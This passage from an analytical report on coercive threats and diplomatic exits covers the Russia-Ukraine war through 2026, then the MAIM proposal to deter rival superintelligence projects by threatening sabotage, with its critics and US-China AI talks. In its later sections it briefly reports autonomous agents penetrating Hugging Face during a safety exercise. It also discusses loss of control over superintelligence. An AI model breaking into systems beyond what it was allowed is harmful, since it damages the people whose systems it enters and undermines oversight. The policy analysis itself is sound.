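But besides viewers, a dictator's audience includes generals, security chiefs and the leaders of private armies, who know who won and are the people who could remove him. Biden's remark about losing power inside Russia makes more sense with them in mind. As for the public, Sundstrom (2022) observes in *The improbable path to peace* that Russians could reach other sources through virtual private networks or Telegram channels, so propaganda alone doesn't account for their strong support for the war. If many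 of them supported the war for reasons of their own, they might not have stopped when the government wanted them to.

Snyder acknowledges that Putin might wait too long to declare victory and lose power as a result. He says outsiders can't save him from that error. That may be true, but they would face the consequences of what he did while he waited, and those consequences were what worried Biden.

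Snyder's argument also implies, though he doesn't say so, that other governments have less reason to believe Putin when he says he can't give up a province. If Putin can explain away any retreat, he has little to fear from audience costs.

### Defeat, annexation and the nuclear alarm

Both sides could soon cite events in their favour. In the second week of September 2022, Ukrainian forces broke through in the Kharkiv region and recaptured most of what Russia held there. The Russian defence ministry called the retreat a regrouping. On 21 September Putin ordered the mobilization of 300,000 reservists and said that if anything threatened Russia's territorial integrity, he would use "all the means at our disposal," as translated in Fox News (2022). On 30 September he annexed four Ukrainian regions, none of which his army fully controlled. From 10 October Russia fired waves of missiles at Ukraine's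 power stations. On 9 November his defence minister ordered the army out of the city of Kherson, the capital of one of the annexed regions. The minister and the commanding general announced the withdrawal on television, and Putin didn't appear.

| Event | Read as support for offering an exit | Read as support for pressing on |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat from Kharkiv region | Defeat brought mobilization and annexation within three weeks | Force moved the Russian army, and nobody had to offer it anything |
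| Mobilization and annexations | A leader in trouble raised the stakes and made his own retreat harder | A leader who could have declared victory chose to fight on |
| Retreat from Kherson | The army had a way out across the river, so nobody tested what it would do if trapped | Putin gave up "Russian" land less than six weeks after annexing it and kept his job |
| No nuclear weapon used | Private warnings and open channels helped, and Ukraine's advance stopped short of a rout | The threats were meant to frighten Ukraine's supporters |

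Kherson is Snyder's best evidence. Putin had told Russians that the city was theirs for ever, then lost it and suffered little for it, though no foreign government had helped him justify the withdrawal. Kharkiv fits Snyder's argument less well. Putin had the same chance to change the subject in September, but he ordered a mobilization, the step most likely to bring the war into Russian homes. Hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country that autumn. Putin could evidently supply his own exit when he wanted to leave a place, but in September he didn't want to leave. If he valued the land or the war itself, an exit offered by others might not have changed that.

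When Putin annexed the regions, he also publicly committed himself to keeping them. If he hoped this would frighten Ukraine into stopping, it failed, and Russia's retreat from Kherson showed the commitment was weaker than he had made it sound.

Whether defeat would lead Russia to escalate depends on what counts as escalation. Mobilization and the bombing of power stations surely count, so people who had warned that a losing Putin would hit back were right to that extent, though Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities since February. It is harder to judge whether defeat would lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

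At the same fundraiser where he wondered about an off-ramp, Biden said the world hadn't faced the prospect of "Armageddon" since 1962. He said Putin wasn't joking about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, because his army was "significantly underperforming." Common Dreams (2022) reported that the speech prompted calls for a diplomatic end to the war. The next day the White House said the president's words weren't based on new intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s nuclear ‘Armageddon’ warning raises questions about deterring Putin*. NewsNation's *Biden’s ‘Armageddon’ talk edges beyond bounds of US intel* (2022) reported that, according to officials, he wanted to send an unvarnished message about the danger.

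Later accounts make the alarm look better founded than it did at the time. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that American agencies had overheard Russian officers discussing the use of a nuclear weapon. He wrote that the CIA put the chance of nuclear use at 50 percent or more if Ukrainian forces broke the Russian lines and looked ready to retake Crimea. Bob Woodward's *War*, published the same year, also gives a figure of about 50 percent. William Burns, then the CIA director, said in September 2024 that there had been a genuine risk in the autumn of 2022, but that the West shouldn't let Russian threats intimidate it unnecessarily.

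The nuclear risk in Sanger's account was conditional, and the condition wasn't met at Kherson. The Russian troops there had their backs to the Dnipro, a wide river whose bridges Ukraine had been shelling all summer, but they got across. Russia said that about 30,000 troops withdrew. No rout followed, and the Ukrainians didn't reach Crimea. Suppose that one official had thought there was an even chance of a nuclear strike after a collapse in the south and almost none otherwise, and that another had thought there was almost none in either case. Both would have expected no strike after the withdrawal, so neither would have had much reason to change his mind afterwards. Some people say that autumn 2022 exposed a bluff, and others say that restraint averted a catastrophe, but the episode doesn't provide enough evidence for either claim.

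The American government responded to the risk mostly with threats. It warned Moscow, publicly and privately, of catastrophic consequences, and in mid-November Burns repeated the warning to the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had also spoken publicly against nuclear threats. Charillon could fairly cite the Ankara meeting in his favor, since it used the sort of channel he wanted to keep open. But Burns went there to deliver a warning about nuclear use, not to help Putin save face. Washington gave Putin a way out in the most basic sense, that he would face no new consequences if Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

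Snyder's view shifted that autumn. In June he had written that the system would keep Putin in power regardless of what happened outside Russia. On 5 October, in *How Does the Russo-Ukrainian War End?* (Snyder, 2022), he wrote that Ukraine's victories mattered because they put pressure on Russian politics, and that regimes like Putin's are "deceptively brittle." He expected a struggle for power rather than the use of nuclear weapons, with the Wagner mercenaries and the Chechen forces keeping their best troops out of a losing battle, as Ravitch (2022) summarises the argument. The two opinions are compatible if television protects a dictator only until his rivals stop fearing him. But in that case battlefield defeat can threaten Putin, and he has a reason to fear it that television can't remove.

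The struggle for power did come in June 2023, when Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, sent an armed column towards Moscow. He called it off within a day. Putin stayed in power, and the war continued.

### Macron's change of tone

Macron was still irritating eastern European governments in December 2022, when he suggested that a future settlement include security guarantees for Russia. Czechia and several other countries gave the French foreign ministry a written protest. According to ERR News' *Estonia joins Eastern European states in protesting Macron remarks*, the protest described earlier Russian ideas about European security as attempts to divide and weaken the continent.

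Macron's tone had changed markedly by 2024. That February he refused to rule out sending Western troops to Ukraine. *La politique russe d'Emmanuel Macron* (Minic, 2024) examines the stages and roots of his new approach to Russia. In March 2025 he said that Russia "does not give the impression it sincerely wants peace" and that Europe and the United States had to press it into accepting a ceasefire (Fontemaggi, 2025).

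By 2025 Macron was saying something close to what McFaul had said in June 2022, that Putin would negotiate only when his army couldn't keep advancing, whether or not he was humiliated. Macron's critics can treat this as an admission that he was wrong, though he had never proposed an exit instead of pressure. He stopped talking about Russian feelings but still believed that Europe would eventually have to talk to Moscow. In November 2026 he said he was ready to represent Europe in talks with Russia, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

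### The negotiations of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 promising a quick peace, and his envoys offered Russia far more than Macron had described. A ceasefire on the existing front line would have left Russia holding about a fifth of Ukraine. Ukraine repeatedly accepted American ceasefire proposals during 2025, and Russia consistently refused to stop fighting, as York (2025) records in *End to war 'depends on Russia's commitment to peace,' Ukraine, US agree*.

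Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Istanbul in May, June and July 2025. Russia wanted Ukraine to recognise the annexations and limit the size of its army. The talks produced prisoner exchanges but no truce. In November, Ukraine's deputy foreign minister, Serhiy Kyslytsya, said the talks were suspended. He thought Russia had proposed working groups mainly to persuade Washington that things were going well and so avoid more sanctions (Antena 3's *Ucraina anunță suspendarea negocierilor de pace cu Rusia* (2025)). If he was right, Russia used the talks to reduce the pressure without conceding anything, as critics of off-ramps had warned.

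In January 2026 Putin received Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, in the Kremlin. An aide said afterwards that a lasting settlement required solving the territorial question by a formula from Trump's meeting with Putin in Anchorage the previous August. Russia was demanding the fifth of the Donetsk region that Ukraine still held, according to 444's *Ismét Moszkvában tárgyalt Trump küldöttsége* (2026). If Ukraine gave up that land, it would lose its strongest fortifications in the east, much as Czechoslovakia lost its own when it gave up the Sudetenland.

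Here Ukraine is the target of the coercive threat. Snyder had said in 2022 that the Ukrainians were the ones who were really cornered, and that Zelensky, unlike Putin, couldn't change the story and would have to win voters' support. The draft settlement Zelensky published in December 2025 supports his view. It allowed for a free economic zone in the part of the Donbas that Ukraine held. Both armies would pull back and an international force would keep them apart. But Ukrainians would first have to approve the zone in a referendum, and Zelensky wanted a ceasefire of at least 60 days in which to hold the vote.

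Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở"* (2026) reports a claim by Belarus's ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, that Russia, Ukraine and the United States had all agreed to a demilitarized zone by then. Lukashenko says that Putin lost faith in the arrangement after a drone attack on one of Putin's residences on 29 December. Ukraine denied attacking the residence, and Lukashenko, as an ally of Putin, is not a neutral witness.

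A few weeks later, Ukraine had its own reason for distrust. Zelensky accused Moscow of using an American-backed pause in attacks on energy targets to stockpile weapons and then firing a record number of ballistic missiles. Trump declined to condemn the strikes. The Macedonian site Meta.mk reported this in February from the second round of American-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi. Direct talks then stopped for nine months.

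Peace talks resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. The two sides agreed on what Kushner called their biggest release of prisoners yet, but on little else, according to Axadle's *Russia and Ukraine Report Progress in Peace Talks* (2026). Putin received the envoys the next day. The Kremlin usually keeps such meetings private, but it televised a long opening exchange. Putin said that the border in any settlement had to include all four annexed regions, and he rejected demilitarized zones. But he offered a short local truce so that a few hundred civilians could leave the town of Kostyantynivka, according to Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire* (2026). His army's advance had slowed throughout the year.

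So far, it seems that Putin never wanted an exit. He turned down terms that would have let him keep most of what he had taken, and he could have used television to present them as a triumph. His refusal is strong evidence against the idea that fear of humiliation kept him fighting. It is weaker evidence against the view that exits and pressure work together, because American pressure was uneven, and a ruler who thinks he is slowly winning and his opponents are tiring has little reason to take a way out. Zelensky said in November that the result would depend partly on whether the United States was willing to press Russia.

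Each side now wants an assurance that the other regards as a threat. Ukraine wants European troops on its soil after a ceasefire, so that Russia can't rest and attack again. Putin told US envoys that such troops would be legitimate targets and that "the war would resume immediately" (WHDH, *US envoys meet with Putin in the Kremlin after Ukraine talks*). He may fear the troops, or he may want Ukraine to be easy to attack later, and he would say the same thing in either case. Washington has said it is considering a guarantee like NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. An adviser to Macron said this would amount to Ukraine joining NATO, and Russia has demanded all along that Ukraine give up on joining.

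On 19 November Putin invited European officials to Russia to discuss security. France called the invitation encouraging but said it would send someone only if Europe got a full seat at the negotiations. European advisers who had travelled to Abu Dhabi that month had to wait outside the main room (Gândul's *Parisul răspunde invitației lui Putin*). The Europeans have meanwhile resumed their old argument. Kallas, now the European Union's foreign policy chief, wants to open with the most ambitious demands, while Austria and some other governments would start by building confidence, according to Antena 3's *Franța pune condiții înainte ca europenii să meargă la negocieri la Moscova*.

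On 25 November Zelensky's chief of staff, Kyrylo Budanov, said he hoped all the parties, including the Europeans, could meet before Christmas. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there was no date for another round. He warned the Europeans that by setting conditions they would "eliminate their own chances of dialogue," according to Report's *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas* (2026).

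## Threats against rival AI programs

It would be much harder for outsiders to check whether a government has stopped trying to build a more powerful AI than it is to check whether an army has left Kherson or tankers are passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Some writers nonetheless expect states to threaten one another's AI projects, and want states to do so in an orderly way.

The best-known proposal comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

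### What MAIM threatens

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state trying to build superintelligence alone endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it could invent new weapons fast enough to dominate them, and might neutralise their nuclear deterrents. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it is finished, and the state, knowing this, has reason not to start.

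*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses mainly on deterring an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to design better AI systems. Its example is a hypothetical AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person and runs in 10,000 copies. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

They describe a series of escalating responses, starting with espionage and moving on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers, the large buildings full of specialised chips where companies train AI. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also think MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, because big data centers are easy to spot and hard to defend, so the superpowers can already take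 these steps against each other.

They worry that the standoff could turn into a wider conflict. To prevent that, governments would explain the escalation ladder to one another so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for something worse. They would build data centers away from cities, keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states, and agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. One day AI inspectors might examine a site and report only whether it complied.

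### What a state gets for stopping

Hendrycks and colleagues say much less about this. They write that states that accept inspection and similar checks benefit by "reducing the risk of sabotage or preemptive attacks." This is a modest assurance, since the risk is only reduced. They also imagine a later period of détente in which states jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion with "a low risk tolerance and negotiated benefit-sharing." A state that gave up racing would then get a share of the benefits. They do not say who would negotiate the shares, or what a state could do if its rivals got ahead and kept everything.

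*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ends by asking for research on "inducements and credible assurances for benefits sharing" to go with the threats. Making such assurances credible may be difficult. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" that the United States would use a superintelligence peacefully.

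Hendrycks and Khoja use this distrust to explain why rivals would resort to sabotage, but it also makes stopping unattractive. A government that stops its own project while an American one continues is relying on the very assurance that, by their account, it wouldn't believe. It needs to be told that the Americans will stop too, and it needs some way to check.

### Whether anyone could enforce the line

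A government has to notice when a rival has crossed the line, and MIRI doubts that it could. AI systems already help researchers build better ones, and MIRI expects that help to increase smoothly, so there may be no obvious moment when the research becomes fully automatic. A model that a company trains to write software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities beforehand, and they can extend them afterwards. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from a distance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this with a nuclear attack, which the victim can see coming and can hardly mistake for anything else.

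Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. States could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through talks. David Abecassis, another critic, had argued that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years.

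The cyberattack example is of limited help here because a country gives up little by leaving other countries' power grids alone, so it can easily stay well clear of that line. But both the United States and China want the benefits of advanced AI, so they are likely to work close to the line wherever it is. If the line is vague, a government doing permitted work can't be sure that its rival regards the work as permitted. Vagueness may make cheating riskier, but it also raises q, the chance of being punished despite complying.

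MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers who notice the damage can resume from an earlier version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotage each other's projects covertly, and both projects continue at a slower pace. MIRI admits that this is a limited sample, and the players' countries were not really at stake. But there was little other evidence. In April 2025 MIRI was still asking why states weren't using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from export controls.

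Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect any state to keep racing whatever the consequences, but they think MAIM would be useful even if one did. The state would have to spend money defending its project, it might choose less alarming methods, and it would reveal its intentions by refusing inspections. These aims are more modest than preventing superintelligence, and sabotage that only causes delays could achieve them.

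Wildeford and Delaney suspect that the threat of sabotage may not be believable, because the victim could retaliate. In 2018 the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also sketch an alternative policy, in which Washington would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect American AI projects and hide their progress. They call this risky. It would be riskier still if China had already publicly committed to sabotaging any American superintelligence project, since neither government could then back down.

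### Stopping a project by force

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to disable Iran's nuclear program. The comparison shows that their proposal combines coercion with brute force. Threatening a government to make it halt its own AI project is coercion, which requires leaving that government a way out. Sabotage that wrecks the project is brute force, like the American bombing of Iran in June 2025, so no way out is needed.

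Some defenders of threats to sabotage rival AI programs object that researchers at RAND, an American think-tank, called such threats "coercive." They argue that the bid for total power is the coercive act and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. They may be right about who is to blame, but that doesn't give the other government any more reason to halt.

How much the exit matters depends largely on how well sabotage works. If saboteurs could reliably keep a project from ever finishing, the threatener could ignore the other side's wishes. If they can only delay it, the other government rebuilds, and the threatener has to strike again or persuade it to stop. The United States faced this choice with Iran and was still negotiating over hidden uranium after two bombing campaigns. AI developers might recover faster than the Iranians, since a copy of a model can survive the loss of a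 building.

### When halting would pay

The calculation below is this report's own and adapts the earlier inequality to MAIM, using invented figures. It starts from an objection by Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its project whether it halts or suffers sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. The earlier inequality assumed that a defiant target keeps what it was fighting for, but sabotage takes that away.

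Suppose the project is worth 40 to the government, and halting it would also bring political embarrassment equal to a loss of 5. If work continues, rivals have a 70% chance of wrecking the project. The government would then lose 28 on average by continuing and 45 by halting. It would continue even if the rivals were certain to succeed, because it would lose only 40.

The threatener could also punish the government outside the project, for example by damaging ordinary data centers. Suppose this adds 60 units of harm, and the government sees a 10% chance of suffering it even if it halts. The government now expects to lose 70 by carrying on and 51 by halting, so it halts. MIRI likewise concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on broader punishment, and warns that this is much more likely to escalate.

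That still leaves out the risk of losing the race. Suppose the government would lose 200 by falling decisively behind a rival. After it halts its project or saboteurs wreck it, its chance of falling behind is 50% if the rival keeps building and 10% if inspectors confirm that the rival has stopped too. For simplicity, a government whose project survives doesn't fall behind.

| What sabotage destroys | What the rival does with its own project | Cost of carrying on | Cost of halting | Result |
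|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project only | Has none | 28 | 45 | Carries on |
| The project and other assets | Has none | 70 | 51 | Halts |
| The project and other assets | Keeps building whatever the target does | 140 | 151 | Carries on |
| The project and other assets | Stops if the target stops | 140 | 71 | Halts |
| The project only | Stops if the target stops | 98 | 65 | Halts |
| The project only | Stops whatever the target does | 42 | 65 | Carries on |

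In the third row, the threat is as severe as in the second, but halting would leave the government vulnerable to a rival that hasn't stopped. In the fifth, the threat works without endangering anything outside the project, because a government that continues also faces a rival that continues. The threatener's own restraint is therefore part of the way out, and it must depend on what the target does. A rival that stops unconditionally, as in the last row, gives the target a reason to race ahead alone.

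The target government also has to be able to verify that its rival has halted. With the fifth row's figures, halting is the better choice only if the government puts the chance of falling behind after a mutual halt below 26.5%. A rival's promise alone might not bring its estimate that low.

By the definitions used earlier, this restraint is a concession as well as an assurance, since the threatener gives up a project of its own. It is a large concession for a country that thinks it is winning. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance, because it could use that dominance to make the world order more liberal and democratic.

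A government that fears losing control of its own project should value it at less than 40 and might stop for its own sake. Wang wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he and his co-authors had warned in 2025 that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

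RAND's objection is weaker before a project starts, because a government that never starts one keeps the billions it would have spent. The threat should therefore work better as deterrence than as compellence.

Halting its AI program could also be less frightening for a country that can hope to steal a rival's model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that keeping out a superpower's spies could take years of extreme effort. But a country would be unwise to rely on theft for long, since AI may itself improve computer security.

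### Who can give the assurance

All the obstacles that Pauly found in nuclear disputes would also affect threats against rival AI programs, beginning with tied demands. The United States and China discuss AI within their trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), their first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Washington also limits the chips that China can buy. If China halted a project, Washington could still keep those limits because of a trade dispute or to preserve its lead. The limits would also make it harder for China to catch up if an American promise to stop turned out to be false.

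Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May 2026 that the US and Chinese governments discuss chip exports separately from AI to improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Separate meetings would also make it clearer what a government would get in return for a concession on AI. But Washington could then no longer offer chips, which may be the inducement China wants most, in return for restraint.

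The American government is also divided. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that officials in Beijing blamed divisions inside the administration for the new curbs, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. If Beijing can't tell which department will act next, it has reason to doubt a promise from any of them.

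Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the fear of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can tell who carries it out. But secrecy makes it harder to trust a promise not to sabotage a state that complies. Complicated software often fails by accident, so a government that has halted its dangerous project may see its permitted systems break down without knowing whether its rival has broken its word. It may not even know which rival to suspect, since under MAIM any state that feels threatened enough might act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose own AI program is weak, might prefer a preventive war to being left behind, and a Chinese promise wouldn't protect an American project from a Russian attack.

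AI systems can also do damage that no government ordered. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents, built with OpenAI's models, penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might well have mistaken it for an American attack.

Inspections would help with some of these suspicions, but they would also help the threatener choose targets. Anyone with satellites can already locate a large data center, but inspectors could also learn which sites matter most, how well the owners protect them and how far the work has progressed. If the work is further along than the threatener thought, the cheater's dilemma returns. AI inspectors that issue only a verdict would ease this problem if both sides trusted them, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the idea speculative.

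MIRI points out that the plan is circular, because a government is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but needs the inspections to know when sabotage is justified. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would also mean giving up some useful AI, so a state would have to be offered more to agree.

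The choice of target also affects whether a threat ends when the government complies. A threat against one training run, the long computation that produces a new model, partly lapses once the run stops, because little is left to attack. In that respect it is rather like Pauly's ideal stick. It lapses only partly, because spies who have found a way into a company can use it again on the next project. A threat against data centers doesn't lapse, since the buildings are still there after the halt, running software for hospitals and banks as well as for the AI company. MIRI may be right that threatening only the training run is too weak, but a threat against data centers needs a much better promise not to attack once the government has complied.

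### Time for covert work

An exit could also give a cheat time to work in secret, and the lost time could be unusually damaging in AI. If one government negotiates for three months while another secretly keeps working at a normal pace, the cheat gains three months. If the cheat has recursive self-improvement running at ten times that pace, it gains two and a half years of normal progress. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. At ten times the normal pace, China would catch up in less than three weeks if the Americans stood still.

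These figures probably overstate the danger. A secret project would have fewer chips than an open one, and Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI's capability depends mainly on computing power. But Wildeford and Delaney think developers may learn to spread their work over many sites or conceal it underground, and a cheat could then hide a larger project.

A halt is also easy to reverse. Iran kept the means to resume its nuclear work when it stopped in 2003, and an AI developer can keep a copy of the unfinished model. The threatener could insist on something more lasting, such as removing the chips, but the target would then give up more by complying.

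The fear that the target will keep working in secret is a better reason to arrange inspections early than to refuse an exit. A government that expects sabotage whatever it does has at least as much reason to hide its work as one that has been offered an exit. The threatener can also keep its threat in force until inspectors have confirmed the halt, so offering an exit doesn't require easing the pressure before then. A workable exit requires the threatener to halt too, so the target has the same fear about the threatener.

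### Automatic triggers

If an AI could recursively improve itself faster than a cabinet could debate a response, governments may be tempted to decide in advance that agreed evidence of a violation will trigger sabotage without further discussion. This would make the threat more believable, because a leader who lost his nerve couldn't stop it. It could also strengthen the assurance that a rival who complies won't be sabotaged, since a government couldn't use a response that depends only on the agreed evidence as leverage in a trade dispute. The problem is that a false alarm could also trigger sabotage.

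Suppose monitors raise an alarm 90% of the time when a state has crossed the line and 20% of the time when it hasn't. With an automatic response, the chance of punishment is 0.9 after defiance and 0.2 after compliance, a gap of 0.7. Leaders who review each alarm might dismiss three-quarters of the false ones, but also lose their nerve after a third of the real ones. The chances would be 0.6 and 0.05, a gap of 0.55, so the automatic response gives the state more reason to comply. If compliant states set off the alarm 40% of the time, however, the gap is 0.5 either way, and with more false alarms than that, review gives the state more reason to comply.

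If MIRI is right that AI progress is hard to judge from outside, false alarms would be common. The gap also does not account for the danger that a mistaken attack on a nuclear power starts a war. A fixed line encourages a state to do everything just short of it, which MIRI calls salami slicing. The ambiguous lines that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer at least leave leaders free to respond to such behavior.

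Governments could instead drop the threat automatically once inspectors certified the halt, but use their judgement about whether and how to punish. The 1986 American sanctions against South Africa are a model for the automatic exit.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also mention "joint off-switches," whose effect would depend largely on their design. If both governments had to agree before using the switch, a violator could veto it. If either could switch off the other's project without its consent, it could do so even to a rival that had complied. A switch that stopped both countries' projects at once might be safer, because neither could use it to get ahead.

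### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed on little more until May 2026, when Xi and Trump decided in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said at the time that he wanted to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models," TAG24 reported. The strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose also includes keeping powerful AI from terrorists. This goal is easier to agree on because neither government has to restrain itself.

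Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September. During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the leaders had also agreed on the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

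Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Experts who spoke to VOA thought the governments might set up a system for reporting incidents but would not discuss comprehensive rules. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A working channel could still support an assurance, because a government could use it to explain that damage was accidental before the other side retaliated.

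According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Chinese account says that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

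These statements could help leaders save face. Wildeford and Delaney predicted that American politicians might portray any settlement under a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail. A president who wanted to halt fully automated AI research could now say he was applying a principle both countries had already endorsed.

But neither government has publicly offered to stop if the other does. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report relayed by Mint, but he has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation." These remarks would give a Chinese official little reason to expect American restraint in return for China's. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close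 enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives Beijing another reason to keep going. He said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

The US and Chinese governments confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue and prepared for it through their trade channels, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so any bargaining over AI will probably have to share the agenda with tariffs.
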